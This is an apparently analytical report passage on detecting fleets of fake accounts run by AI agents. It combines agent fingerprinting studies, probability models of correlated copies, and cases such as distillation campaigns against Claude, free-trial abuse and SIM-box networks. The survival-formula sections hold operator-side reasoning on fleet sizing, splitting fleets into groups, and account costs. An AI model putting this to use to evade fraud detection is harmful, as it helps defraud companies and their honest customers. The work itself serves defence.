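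Kang and colleagues partly checked for this problem. They removed features that could reveal the machine, such as encryption codes and browser names, and trained the classifier again. The F1 for recognizing people from encryption features fell from 0.966 to 0.836, so the laptop had probably helped. The F1 from behavior stayed at 1.000, which is good evidence that it did not depend on identifying the machine. But the sample had only 30 people, so even with no mistakes in it, the classifier could plausibly mislabel up to about 10% of people in general.

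The people studied were also unrepresentative. *FP-Agent*'s participants were all undergraduates at one university. Someone who navigates with a keyboard or uses a password manager may leave fewer mouse movements and paste more text than a typical student. The studies are therefore stronger evidence that runs of one agent resemble each other than that no honest person resembles an agent.

Most of the agents ran with default settings and, apart from the stealth modes, made no effort to hide. Kang and colleagues argue that imitating a person in every layer at once would take a lot of resources, but they left testing this to future work. The Lille and Rennes researchers noticed changes in several tools within four months, so a classifier trained in January could be out of date by May. Such changes matter less for linking accounts, because copies that sign up in the same week will often run the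 same version.

The larger limitation is that the classifiers were trained to recognize products or models, such as Manus or GPT-5.4, rather than operators. Kang and colleagues say that their method would treat two agents with identical systems as one. If 200,000 of a website's 10 million accounts used the same agent, sharing its fingerprint would add only 5.6 bits of evidence that two accounts have the same owner, whereas sharing a payment card that no other account uses would add over 22 bits.

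An operator's instructions might limit how an agent searches. Lugoloobi and colleagues gave four models a standard procedure for shopping, with rules such as inspecting results in order. The F1 of a classifier trained on visits without the procedure fell from 0.917 to 0.443 when the models followed it, so the instructions had changed their behavior. After the researchers retrained the classifier on visits with the procedure, it told the models apart with an F1 of 0.955.

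If instructions leave traces of their own, a company might be able to distinguish one operator's thousand copies of an agent from a thousand customers who each use that agent for their own purposes. None of the four papers tested this. Within each task, all runs of an agent had essentially the same instructions, as a fleet's copies would, but no second operator used the same agent with different instructions. An experiment with 50 operators, each running 20 copies of the same agent, would measure whether two copies with the same operator look more alike than two copies with different operators.

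## When does running more copies raise the chance of success?

The probability model below shows when extra copies help an operator who needs only one account, and when they help an operator who wants to keep many accounts open. Its rates are assumptions, not measurements from any company.

### At least one success

Suppose each agent copy has a 5% chance of passing a sign-up check, and an operator runs 100 copies. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so the chance of at least one success is 99.4%. If the copies are perfectly correlated, they all pass or all fail, so the chance of at least one success is 5%, the same as for one copy. The expected number of successes is five in both cases, because perfectly correlated copies produce 100 successes 5% of the time.

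Real copies probably fall between these extremes. One way to model this is to assume that all the copies have the same pass rate at a given check, but that the operator doesn't know the rate in advance. It might be almost zero at one website and 20% at another, with an average of 5%. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, then the number of successes follows a beta-binomial distribution. The chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

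*P* = 1 − ∏ (*b* + *i*)/(*a* + *b* + *i*), for *i* = 0 to *N* − 1

where *a* = *p*(1/*ρ* − 1) and *b* = (1 − *p*)(1/*ρ* − 1). Here *p* is the average pass rate and *ρ* is the outcome correlation. With *p* = 0.05 and *ρ* = 0.1, *a* is 0.45, *b* is 8.55, and 100 copies have about a 69% chance of at least one success. The expected number is still five. A correlation of 0.1 means that after one copy passes, the chance that a second one passes rises from 5% to 14.5%.

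*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses this distribution to predict how often a language model will succeed at least once in many attempts. The researchers fit it to a small number of attempts, and it predicted the results of 10,000 attempts per problem better than earlier methods did.

| Copies | Independent | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
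|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% | 14% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 69% | 23% | 5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 88% | 31% | 5% |

At a correlation of 0.1, 100 copies have about the same chance of success as 23 independent attempts, and 1,000 copies have about the same chance as only 42. The extra copies add little because most of the remaining failures happen at checks that this agent almost never passes.

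Correlation between attempts helps an operator who needs many successes at once. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least 20 of 100 copies pass is about one in ten million. At a correlation of 0.1, it is about 5%, because the operator sometimes faces a check that is easy for the agent, and many copies then pass.

### Backup pumps and separately written programs

Engineers faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. A power station may have three pumps when it needs only one, so cooling stops only if all three fail. Similarly, an operator who needs one account fails only if every copy does. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define a common-cause failure as an event in which several components fail because of a shared cause, which can defeat the purpose of having backups. The nuclear industry has had guidelines for modelling these events since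 1975.

The simplest method, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all of them. Suppose each of three pumps has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. If 10% of failures have a common cause, all three fail about one time in a thousand, and adding a fourth pump makes almost no difference. According to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants still treat common-cause failures as important contributors to risk. Most of these assessments use more detailed models, in which a shared cause can disable some components but not others.

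Pumps of the same type share a design, a manufacturer and often a maintenance crew. Some engineers proposed N-version programming because they expected more independence from people who write their own programs. In this method, several teams each write a program for the same task, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by Knight and Leveson in the mid-1980s, describes a test of whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random test cases.

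Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They actually did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

The shared faults probably came more from the task than from the teaching, because each of those the researchers first analyzed appeared in programs from both universities. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. The programmer with the most experience of such systems also made several of the same mistakes as others.

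Knight and Leveson note that they tested only one application and that their result does not show that N-version programming never works. Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and the researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misstated what they did. The tenfold excess is still strong evidence that these 27 programs did not fail independently. Showing that failures are independent is harder than showing that they are not. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail.

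Agent copies share far more than those programs did, but a language model's output varies from run to run, while an ordinary program usually makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same input. So the experiment is a reason to doubt that copies are independent, but it doesn't measure how correlated they are.

### Repeated runs of one agent

The most direct evidence comes from running the same agent on the same task several times. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two measures for such tests. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, which is what matters to someone who needs one account, and pass^k is the chance that all of them succeed. When pass@k is much higher than pass^k, success depends heavily on chance, and extra attempts are useful.

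Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks. On average, 19.3% of runs passed. If all the runs had been independent with that pass rate, about 66% of the tasks would have had at least one pass. Only 24 tasks (28%) did, and 12 of those passed all five times.

In these results, differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variation in scores. With 78% as the outcome correlation, the beta-binomial model predicts that 27% of tasks would pass at least once and 13% every time. The actual figures were 28% and 14%. This is encouraging for the model, but some of the agreement may be luck because the 78% describes scores that include partial credit.

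With a correlation of 0.78 and the 5% pass rate assumed earlier, 100 copies would have only about an 11% chance of at least one success. However, the correlation is uncertain even for this agent. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated 50 of the tasks, the results varied between passing, partial credit and failing on 23 of them, more than the 13 or so expected from the first set of runs.

A stronger agent gained even less from repetition. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 computer tasks. The agent solved 42 tasks every time, solved two tasks four times, and never solved the other six. It solved an average of 43.6 tasks per run, and 44 tasks at least once across the five runs.

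Extra attempts helped more in *ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of planning and optimization problems. An agent that combined the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the coding tool Claude Code attempted 107 problems three times each. It solved 47 at least once but only 14 all three times. In the hardest group of 34 problems, it solved 11 at least once and only one all three times. More copies help most when an agent can solve a problem but does so inconsistently, as happened with many of these.

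Running more copies may help with some sign-up checks but not others. An agent that sometimes misclicks on a CAPTCHA may get through on another try. If a check requires a genuine passport and none of the copies has one, each copy's chance of passing is close to zero.

### Would different models help?

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) says that language models have made it much cheaper to produce many versions of a program, and that people have begun experimenting with this. An operator could similarly run several different models, hoping at least one would pass.

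Models from different companies would be less independent than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On a second set of questions, which 349 models had answered, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

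*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. If the models' errors are equally large, averaging their three forecasts reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts.

Mixing models can still help someone who needs only one success. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A majority vote got only 84.3%, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. Someone using the models for legal advice can't get 98.4% because they can't tell which model is right, but an operator can see which copies got into the website. The models were still far from independent.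 Even if each had only a 50% chance of being right, 15 independent models would all have failed on just 0.003% of the questions, but these all failed on 1.6%.

How much a mixture helps depends on how different the models really are. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured the similarity of 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions, since texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. They then measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten other tests, corrected so that zero meant no more agreement than chance. The average was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, so even very different models still had some tendency to fail together. Tieman and Markou suggest comparing whole agents, including their instructions,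 memory and tools, but they tested only models without those additions.

The correlation can also come from whoever does the checking. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that ranked 60 résumés with language models and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When the firms used 20 different models, about 20% got none, which corresponds to an outcome correlation of nearly 0.3 in the beta-binomial model. If all the firms had used one model for the same job, their rankings would have been identical, and 75% of applicants would have got none.

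Some of this correlation is reasonable, since every firm should reject an unsuitable applicant. But it also makes applying to more firms less useful. In a second simulation, in which applicants competed for 30 jobs, submitting 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job if the firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model. Cloud providers don't have a single vacancy to fill, so these ratios don't apply to them directly. But an operator whose copies fail at one company probably gains little by trying 19 others that buy their identity checks from the same supplier.

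### When one account exposes the others

So far, the model has counted only how many copies get in. Now suppose that an operator already has *N* open accounts. The company finds each one directly with probability *d*, and each account it finds exposes any other given account with probability *l*. An account survives if the company doesn't find it directly, which has probability 1 − *d*, and if none of the other *N* − 1 accounts exposes it. Each of the others does so with probability *dl*. The expected number of survivors is therefore

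*S* = *N*(1 − *d*)(1 − *dl*)^(*N* − 1)

Assume that *d* is 5% and *l* is 20%, so *dl* is 1%.

| Accounts in the fleet | Expected survivors | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.7 | 87% |
| 100 | 35 | 35% |
| 200 | 26 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.004% |

The number of surviving accounts peaks when the fleet has about 1/(*dl*) accounts, which is 100 here. Adding more reduces the number of survivors, because each new account can expose existing ones. If accounts never exposed each other, *l* would be zero and 950 of 1,000 would survive.

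An operator who needs only one account to last can therefore still fail by running a large fleet. At least one account almost certainly survives in a fleet of ten, but the chance is at most 4% in a fleet of 1,000.

The operator could try to divide the fleet into unlinked groups. Ten groups of 100 would leave about 351 survivors instead of 0.04, and a hundred groups of ten would leave about 868. But each group would need its own cards, devices and other resources. With these rates, a group of any size would leave at most about 35 survivors on average. If setting up a group costs more than 35 lasting accounts are worth, the operator loses money however the fleet is divided. One overlooked connection, such as a card used in two groups, could also link them again.

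The formula assumes that the company closes the accounts linked directly to a discovered account but doesn't follow links from those accounts to others. A company that groups accounts by connected components, as described earlier, would follow every link. Suppose that any two accounts in a fleet of 100 have a 20% chance of being linked. Almost all of them would then belong to one component, and a single discovery would expose the entire fleet. The fleet would survive only if the company found none of the 100 accounts directly, which has a probability of 0.6%. The expected number of surviving accounts would fall from 35 to 0.6.

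Failed attempts can also leave evidence. In the earlier example, each of the operator's copies has a 5% chance of passing, and the attempts are assumed here to be independent. If the company examines only the accounts that get in, 100 attempts leave about 4.5 lasting accounts and 1,000 leave about 29. If it can find failed attempts just as easily, and links them to successful ones, 100 attempts leave about 1.8 lasting accounts and 1,000 leave 0.002. A company that deletes its records of rejected sign-ups therefore loses much of its advantage over an operator who relies on volume.

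### Replacing lost accounts

An operator doesn't have to keep the same accounts forever. To keep a fleet at a constant size, the operator has to open as many accounts as the company closes:

new accounts per day = fleet size / average lifetime in days

An operator with 20,000 accounts that last 30 days on average needs about 667 replacements a day. If the company reduces the average lifetime to three days, the operator needs about 6,667 a day. Faster detection makes replacement more expensive and easier to notice.

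The replacements must also pass the velocity checks at sign-up. Under a limit of five sign-ups per internet address per day, 667 successful sign-ups require at least 134 addresses a day. If only 5% of attempts succeed, the operator needs about 13,300 attempts and 2,700 addresses a day. The rise in total sign-ups can also be a signal. At a company with 1,000 honest sign-ups a day, 667 more would be hard to miss, but at one with 100,000 they would add less than 1%, which ordinary variation could hide. The larger company would have to find something the new accounts share.

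Replacing closed accounts works poorly when accounts need time to become valuable. Suppose a cloud provider grants GPUs only after 60 days of use, and each account has the same chance of being closed every day and lasts 30 days on average. Only about 14% of accounts would last long enough, so the operator would have to open about seven for each one that gets GPUs. Replacement works better for a fleet that only needs to post messages, because it can use each new account immediately.

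### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that every attempt has the same fixed chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts, so it excludes agents that revise their approach after a failure. Kazdan and colleagues state that their method has the same limitation.

Copies could succeed more often if they learn from one another. Suppose 100 copies try one after another, each with a 5% chance until one succeeds. That copy then shares its method, and every later copy has a 90% chance. The expected number of successes is about 73, compared with five without sharing. But the later copies would all use the same method, which would probably make them easier to link. An operator who needs only one account gains nothing from the later successes.

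After finding one account, the company might also write a rule for that account's pattern, which would raise *l* for the rest of the fleet and lower the pass rate for new copies. Raising *l* from 20% to 50% would cut the expected survivors in a fleet of 100 from 35 to about eight. An operator who notices the closures may then change the copies, which would lower *l* again. The formula describes only one round, so it can't predict who would win over many.

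The calculation also leaves out when detection happens. If 1,000 accounts spend their free credits before the company investigates, the expected number of survivors is still 0.04, but the operator already has everything they wanted. Delay matters less to the company if most of an account's value comes later, as with quotas that rise over time.

The chance of direct detection, *d*, also varies with fleet size. A velocity check might ignore five sign-ups from one address but flag all six when a sixth arrives, so *d* can jump as a fleet grows. Small fleets may be safer than the formula suggests, because systems such as SynchroTrap ignore small clusters.

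Finally, *l* is partly the company's choice. Acting on weaker matches would raise it but would also produce more false positives. If the fleet's agent became popular with honest customers, the company might have to ignore the similarity between copies, and *l* would fall even though the copies were as alike as before.

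## What happened when people ran thousands of accounts at once?

The experiments with AI agents recorded one visit at a time, and the survival formula used assumed rates. Real cases in which one operator ran thousands of accounts, often with ordinary scripts, are better evidence of what happens at that scale. Companies and police have described several of these cases, usually giving the number of accounts and some of what linked them, but seldom how long each account lasted.

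### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect replies from its model Claude and train their own models to copy its abilities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, or about 667 per account. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and developers often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic says these campaigns broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial use of Claude in China.

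An average of 667 exchanges per account is modest, since an honest customer making 22 exchanges a day would reach it in a month. A limit strict enough to stop the average account in the fleet would therefore also stop many busy customers. But usage differed greatly between companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so its accounts must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

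Anthropic says the companies bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude and other AI models through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. The customer of such a service loses little when an account closes, because the reseller has to find the replacement.

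DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent their requests in coordinated bursts. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek was spreading its work across accounts to get more done and avoid detection. But dividing one job among many accounts also made them behave alike, and account graphs and systems such as SynchroTrap are designed to detect shared payment methods and matching timing.

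The requests themselves also linked the accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any office worker might write. Variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. An operator can change cards or addresses without affecting the result, but has to keep asking about a skill to collect training data on it.

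Moonshot used several types of account and reached Claude by different routes, which made it harder to see that the accounts belonged together. Anthropic identified Moonshot by matching data attached to the requests with the public profiles of senior staff. A company can close a fleet without identifying the operator, as long as it knows that the accounts have the same one.

Anthropic doesn't report how long the accounts lasted, but the MiniMax case shows that an operator can gain a lot before losing them. Anthropic detected that campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax would still have the replies it had already collected after its accounts were closed.

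All of this is the account of Anthropic, which competes with the three companies and uses the campaigns in the same post to argue for US export controls on advanced chips. The post includes no data that outsiders could use to check who was responsible. The counts of accounts and exchanges are probably more reliable than the attribution because they come from Anthropic's records, although deciding which accounts were fraudulent also took judgement. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, which relays a later CNBC report, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba did not respond to CNBC's requests for comment, so there is no competing version to compare with Anthropic's.

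### Campaigns after February

The campaigns continued after the accusations. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic next accused Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. In September, Anthropic published a longer report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). DeepSeek's total for only 14 days in July was 12.1 million, about 80 times its figure in the February post.

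Alibaba's two totals cover overlapping dates, so they can't be added together. Some of the growth may reflect better detection, since Anthropic says it has built tools to find coordinated accounts. If the attributions are right, bans and publicity still had not stopped Moonshot or DeepSeek five months after the first accusation.

The figures allow a rough comparison of how hard each fleet used its accounts.

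| Campaign, as Anthropic attributes it | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, spring 2026 | over 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 days | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 day | 860 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | 5,380 | nearly 300,000 | 10 days | 6 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | 282 |

The averages are accurate only if every account was active for the whole period. If Anthropic closed some partway through and others replaced them, the average account was active for fewer days, at a higher rate.

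Moonshot's accounts averaged about six requests a day, no more than a casual user might make. The requests were also unusually varied. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Moonshot forwarded questions from users of its own chatbot, Kimi, and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. A search for repeated prompts would find few matches among requests written by thousands of different people. The accounts were still similar in location, since most appeared to be in Singapore or Japan.

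Alibaba's accounts left a much clearer trace. Infobae reports that every request contained the same instruction, which made Claude set out its reasoning before answering. Searching for that text would link all the accounts. The campaign still became the largest that Anthropic has measured, which shows how much an operator can gain before a company finds and acts on a match. At nearly 3 million exchanges a day, the campaign would pass the 16 million in the February post within six days.

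Stronger protection on one model may only move a fleet of accounts to another. According to Infobae, Zhipu first tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found its defenses too hard to get past and switched to the older Opus 4.6. Some companies may not need accounts at all, because they can buy transcripts. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic accused another company, SenseTime, of training on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors.

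Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CNBC that warning signs include accounts that send thousands of requests instead of a few dozen, and large numbers of new accounts appearing at once. Velocity checks can detect both. A limit on requests per account would miss accounts like Moonshot's, but counting new accounts might reveal them if they were opened at about the same time. In Adevărul's account of the interview, Klein said that stopping the abuse completely is very hard but slowing it is worthwhile.

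### Free trials at AI companies

Many operators want free computing power rather than training data. An AI company that offers a free trial gives each new customer some tokens, the units it uses to measure use of its models, and an operator with many accounts can use or resell them. The payment firm Stripe, whose customers include many AI companies, published several figures on this in 2026. Stripe also sells Radar, a fraud-detection tool, so it benefits when companies worry about the problem.

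Stripe's estimates of how common the abuse is differ widely. Plushcap (2026), a site that summarizes company blogs, citing a March Stripe post, reports that 7.4% of customer sign-ups at AI companies were implicated in multi-account abuse. Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, also put the share at about 7% in Every's *'AI & I' with Emily Glassberg Sands*. But Bakouch's *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* gives a figure of more than one in six.

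Stripe may have counted different things in the two figures, so they don't show that the share more than doubled. Bakouch refers to sign-ups linked to multi-account abuse, while Stripe's *Stop abuse across the customer lifecycle* says one in six registrations come from bad actors already known to Stripe. That could include someone known for an unpaid bill who is opening a first account at a given company. Subscription Insider's *Stripe's AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* describes the figure as a share of attempted sign-ups. If a company rejects someone five times and accepts the sixth attempt, that person adds six to a count of attempts but only one to a count of new accounts.

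The growth figures vary too. Lin and Wang report in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials in February 2026 as in November 2025. Sands said in the Every interview that abuse had quadrupled in six months, but *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking havoc* (Roberts, 2026) quotes her as saying that it had more than doubled in six months. An improved detector will also find more abuse even if the amount stays the same. Free-trial abuse probably rose, but these figures don't establish how fast.

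Lin and Wang report that Radar blocked more than 550,000 trials at four AI companies in two months, saving them an estimated $4.4 million, or about $8 per trial. Subscription Insider reports 3.3 million risky sign-ups blocked in one month at eight AI companies, an average of more than 400,000 per company. According to Bakouch, the voice-software company ElevenLabs blocked 2,000 users a day from abusing its free tier. None of these figures shows how large the fleets were. ElevenLabs's 2,000 users, for example, could be one operator with 2,000 accounts or 500 people with four each.

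An account used for free-trial abuse may need to last only a few minutes. Sands told Roberts that operators use agents to use up the trial's tokens faster than an employee could investigate. Linking the accounts later can't recover those tokens, but it can still protect the next trial.

Radar therefore scores accounts at sign-up, using device fingerprints, IP addresses and email domains linked to earlier abuse anywhere in Stripe's network. Its trial model also checks whether a card has been used for trials that turned into paid subscriptions. If one in six registrations does come from people Stripe already knows, many operators must be reusing something that identifies them.

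Stripe's *How to detect fake users and multiaccount sign-up abuse* recommends matching the response to the strength of the evidence, so that one weak link to other accounts triggers an extra check and four strong links trigger a block.

Sands described an AI company that spent $25 on each trial and converted 4% of trial users into paying customers, so each paying customer cost $625. Roberts reports that one Stripe client raised its conversion rate from one in 25 to one in three by blocking fraudulent accounts. If the number of paying customers stayed the same, the client must have blocked about 88% of trials. But a conversion rate can also rise when a filter blocks some honest customers, as long as it blocks many more abusers.

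Radar could be blocking many honest users. Stripe's product page claims that 95% of the trials it blocks are fraudulent, and Sands said that it was blocking 250,000 trials a week at one large company. At that rate, about 12,500 of those would be honest. Simpler rules can be worse. Some companies blocked all virtual cards (card numbers issued for temporary or limited use), which Sands said make up about 15% of legitimate card transactions at AI companies. The product page also reports that companies using Radar had 42% fewer fraudulent trials, so by Stripe's own measure more than half remained.

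### Free cloud computing

The case closest to an operator renting computing power began before AI agents could sign up for many services. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes a South African group that used free and trial accounts to mine cryptocurrency. Unit 42 found that the group had created more than 130,000 accounts at various cloud services, including 100,723 at Heroku, a service that runs customers' programs.

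At its peak in November 2022, the group opened three to five accounts a minute at GitHub, which stores software and lets users run automated jobs. That is 30 to 50 every ten minutes, enough to trigger AWS's rule of 20 if they all came from one internet address. Unit 42 doesn't report how many addresses the group used. According to Unit 42, the group chose GitHub because accounts were easy to open there, partly due to a weak CAPTCHA.

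Scripts chose the accounts' usernames from dictionary words or random strings, and the mining jobs came from one template with some details varied. These similarities could have helped GitHub find the accounts, but the group didn't need any of them to last. It used each one until the free time or credit ran out, then left any bill unpaid. One of the largest debts that Unit 42 found was only $190, which a cloud provider might write off without investigating. Small debts like this can add up across many accounts. Unit 42 suspects that the total was much larger, but has no figure for it or for the group's earnings.

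The group was active for more than three years, starting no later than August 2019. Unit 42 concluded with high confidence that the group had used false profiles and card details for some accounts. Cloud Security Alliance's *The discovery of a massive cryptomining operation leveraging GitHub Actions* notes that cloud providers often respond to this kind of abuse by requiring a card. This requirement works only if the provider detects false or stolen details before it provides the computing power.

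Getting GPUs from AWS this way would have been harder, because the accounts would have had to stay open until AWS raised their quotas. The group made its money by abandoning accounts quickly, and its record doesn't show that it could have kept thousands of them in good standing for weeks.

### Phone numbers and ready-made accounts

Many websites require a phone code at sign-up, which should make each extra account more expensive. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*, tracked what vendors charge to receive these codes in 197 countries for more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price over the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. It was much higher in Australia ($3.24) and Japan ($4.93), where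 SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID.

At the US price of $0.26 each, codes for a fleet of 20,000 accounts would cost $5,200, and the 667 daily replacements calculated earlier would cost about $173 a day. One code costs about 3% of the value of a trial that includes $8 of computing power, or about 1% if the trial includes $25. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Jerusalem Post.

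Some codes don't work. When the researchers tried to verify fake US accounts on Facebook, they succeeded 21% of the time with numbers from one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with numbers from another. They attribute much of the difference to the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms recognize and block them, while numbers from physical SIM cards look like ordinary customers' numbers. If both vendors charged $0.26 and gave no refunds, a successful verification would cost about $1.24 with the first vendor and at most $0.29 with the second. A failed attempt can also lead a platform to ban the internet address used for it.

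The suppliers can be very large. In October 2025, police in Latvia shut down a network that rented out phone numbers. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports seven arrests. According to Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation*, police seized about 1,200 SIM boxes with 40,000 active cards. These devices hold many SIM cards and connect them to mobile networks. TechNadu's *Europol Dismantles Major SIM Box Cybercrime-as-a-Service Network, Five Arrested* reports that police also seized hundreds of thousands of other cards and that the service had helped create more than 49 million fake accounts.

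That is about 1,225 accounts for every active card, or about 144 if the network had also used 300,000 of the other cards. A limit on accounts per phone number might still have missed them. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge research, says vendors can use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms, so each website might count only one account per number. No website could see which numbers came from the same SIM box, although police could find out once they had the equipment.

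Investigators connected the network to about 3,200 fraud cases in Austria and Latvia. CyberScoop reported losses of about $5.3 million in Austria and $490,000 in Latvia. There were roughly 15,000 fake accounts for every case, but other accounts may have been used for fraud elsewhere, since the network rented numbers to customers around the world and the count covers only two countries. As with the proxy services, the people who supplied the numbers didn't necessarily use the accounts themselves.

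A buyer can also skip registration. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes shops that advertise ready-made accounts, including AWS accounts and Google advertising accounts priced from £5 to €300. One shop advertises TikTok accounts as already identity-verified under China's real-name rules. The advertisements don't prove that the accounts work or stay open, but if they do, an agent that can't pass a KYC check might use an account that a real person has already verified. A provider could catch this by repeating the face match before granting a larger quota, though this would be somewhat inconvenient for honest customers.

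### The fleets missing from the record

The cases described here include only fleets that somebody found, so they can't show what share of fleets companies catch. They probably also make shared cards, matching prompts and coordinated timing look like more reliable signals than they are, because some of these fleets were found through those signals.

The first report on the mining group found only a small fraction of the accounts later attributed to it. In October 2022, the security firm Sysdig reported more than 30 GitHub accounts, 2,000 Heroku accounts and 900 accounts at a third service, Buddy. Unit 42 later counted more than 130,000 accounts, over 40 times as many, and warned that its view of the GitHub accounts was limited. It reached that total by analyzing more than 250 gigabytes of material from the group's own operation, which a cloud provider looking only at its own customers would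 not have. The number of new GitHub accounts the group created also rose sharply in November, the month after Sysdig's report.

The record also leaves out most fleets that websites reject at sign-up, which may add to one of Stripe's totals but rarely become case studies. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones. The record therefore favors fleets that were large, got in, and attracted attention afterwards. It is good evidence that one network can run 20,000 accounts at once and that a small group can open 130,000 over several years. But it provides almost no evidence about an operator who runs ten accounts carefully. The survival formula suggests such an operator would lose only one or two.

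## What changes when honest customers also use identical agents?

A fingerprint that 1,000 accounts share is good evidence of a fleet only if few honest customers have it. If a popular agent gives all its users nearly the same fingerprint, a company that blocks everyone who matches will lose real customers. How many it loses depends on how common the agent is.

### How popular an agent has to be

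Suppose that 1% of a website's sign-ups are fraudulent and that half of those show a certain agent's fingerprint. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a matching sign-up is fraudulent:

*P* = *fs* / [*fs* + (1 − *f*)*h*]

Here *f* is the share of sign-ups that are fraudulent (1%), *s* is the share of fraudulent sign-ups with the fingerprint (50%), and *h* is the share of honest sign-ups with it. Out of 100,000 sign-ups, 1,000 are fraudulent, and 500 of those match the fingerprint. The number of honest sign-ups that match depends on *h*.

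| Honest sign-ups with the fingerprint | Honest matches | Fraudulent matches | Probability that a match is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | 500 | 83% |
| 1% | 990 | 500 | 34% |
| 10% | 9,900 | 500 | 5% |
| 50% | 49,500 | 500 | 1% |

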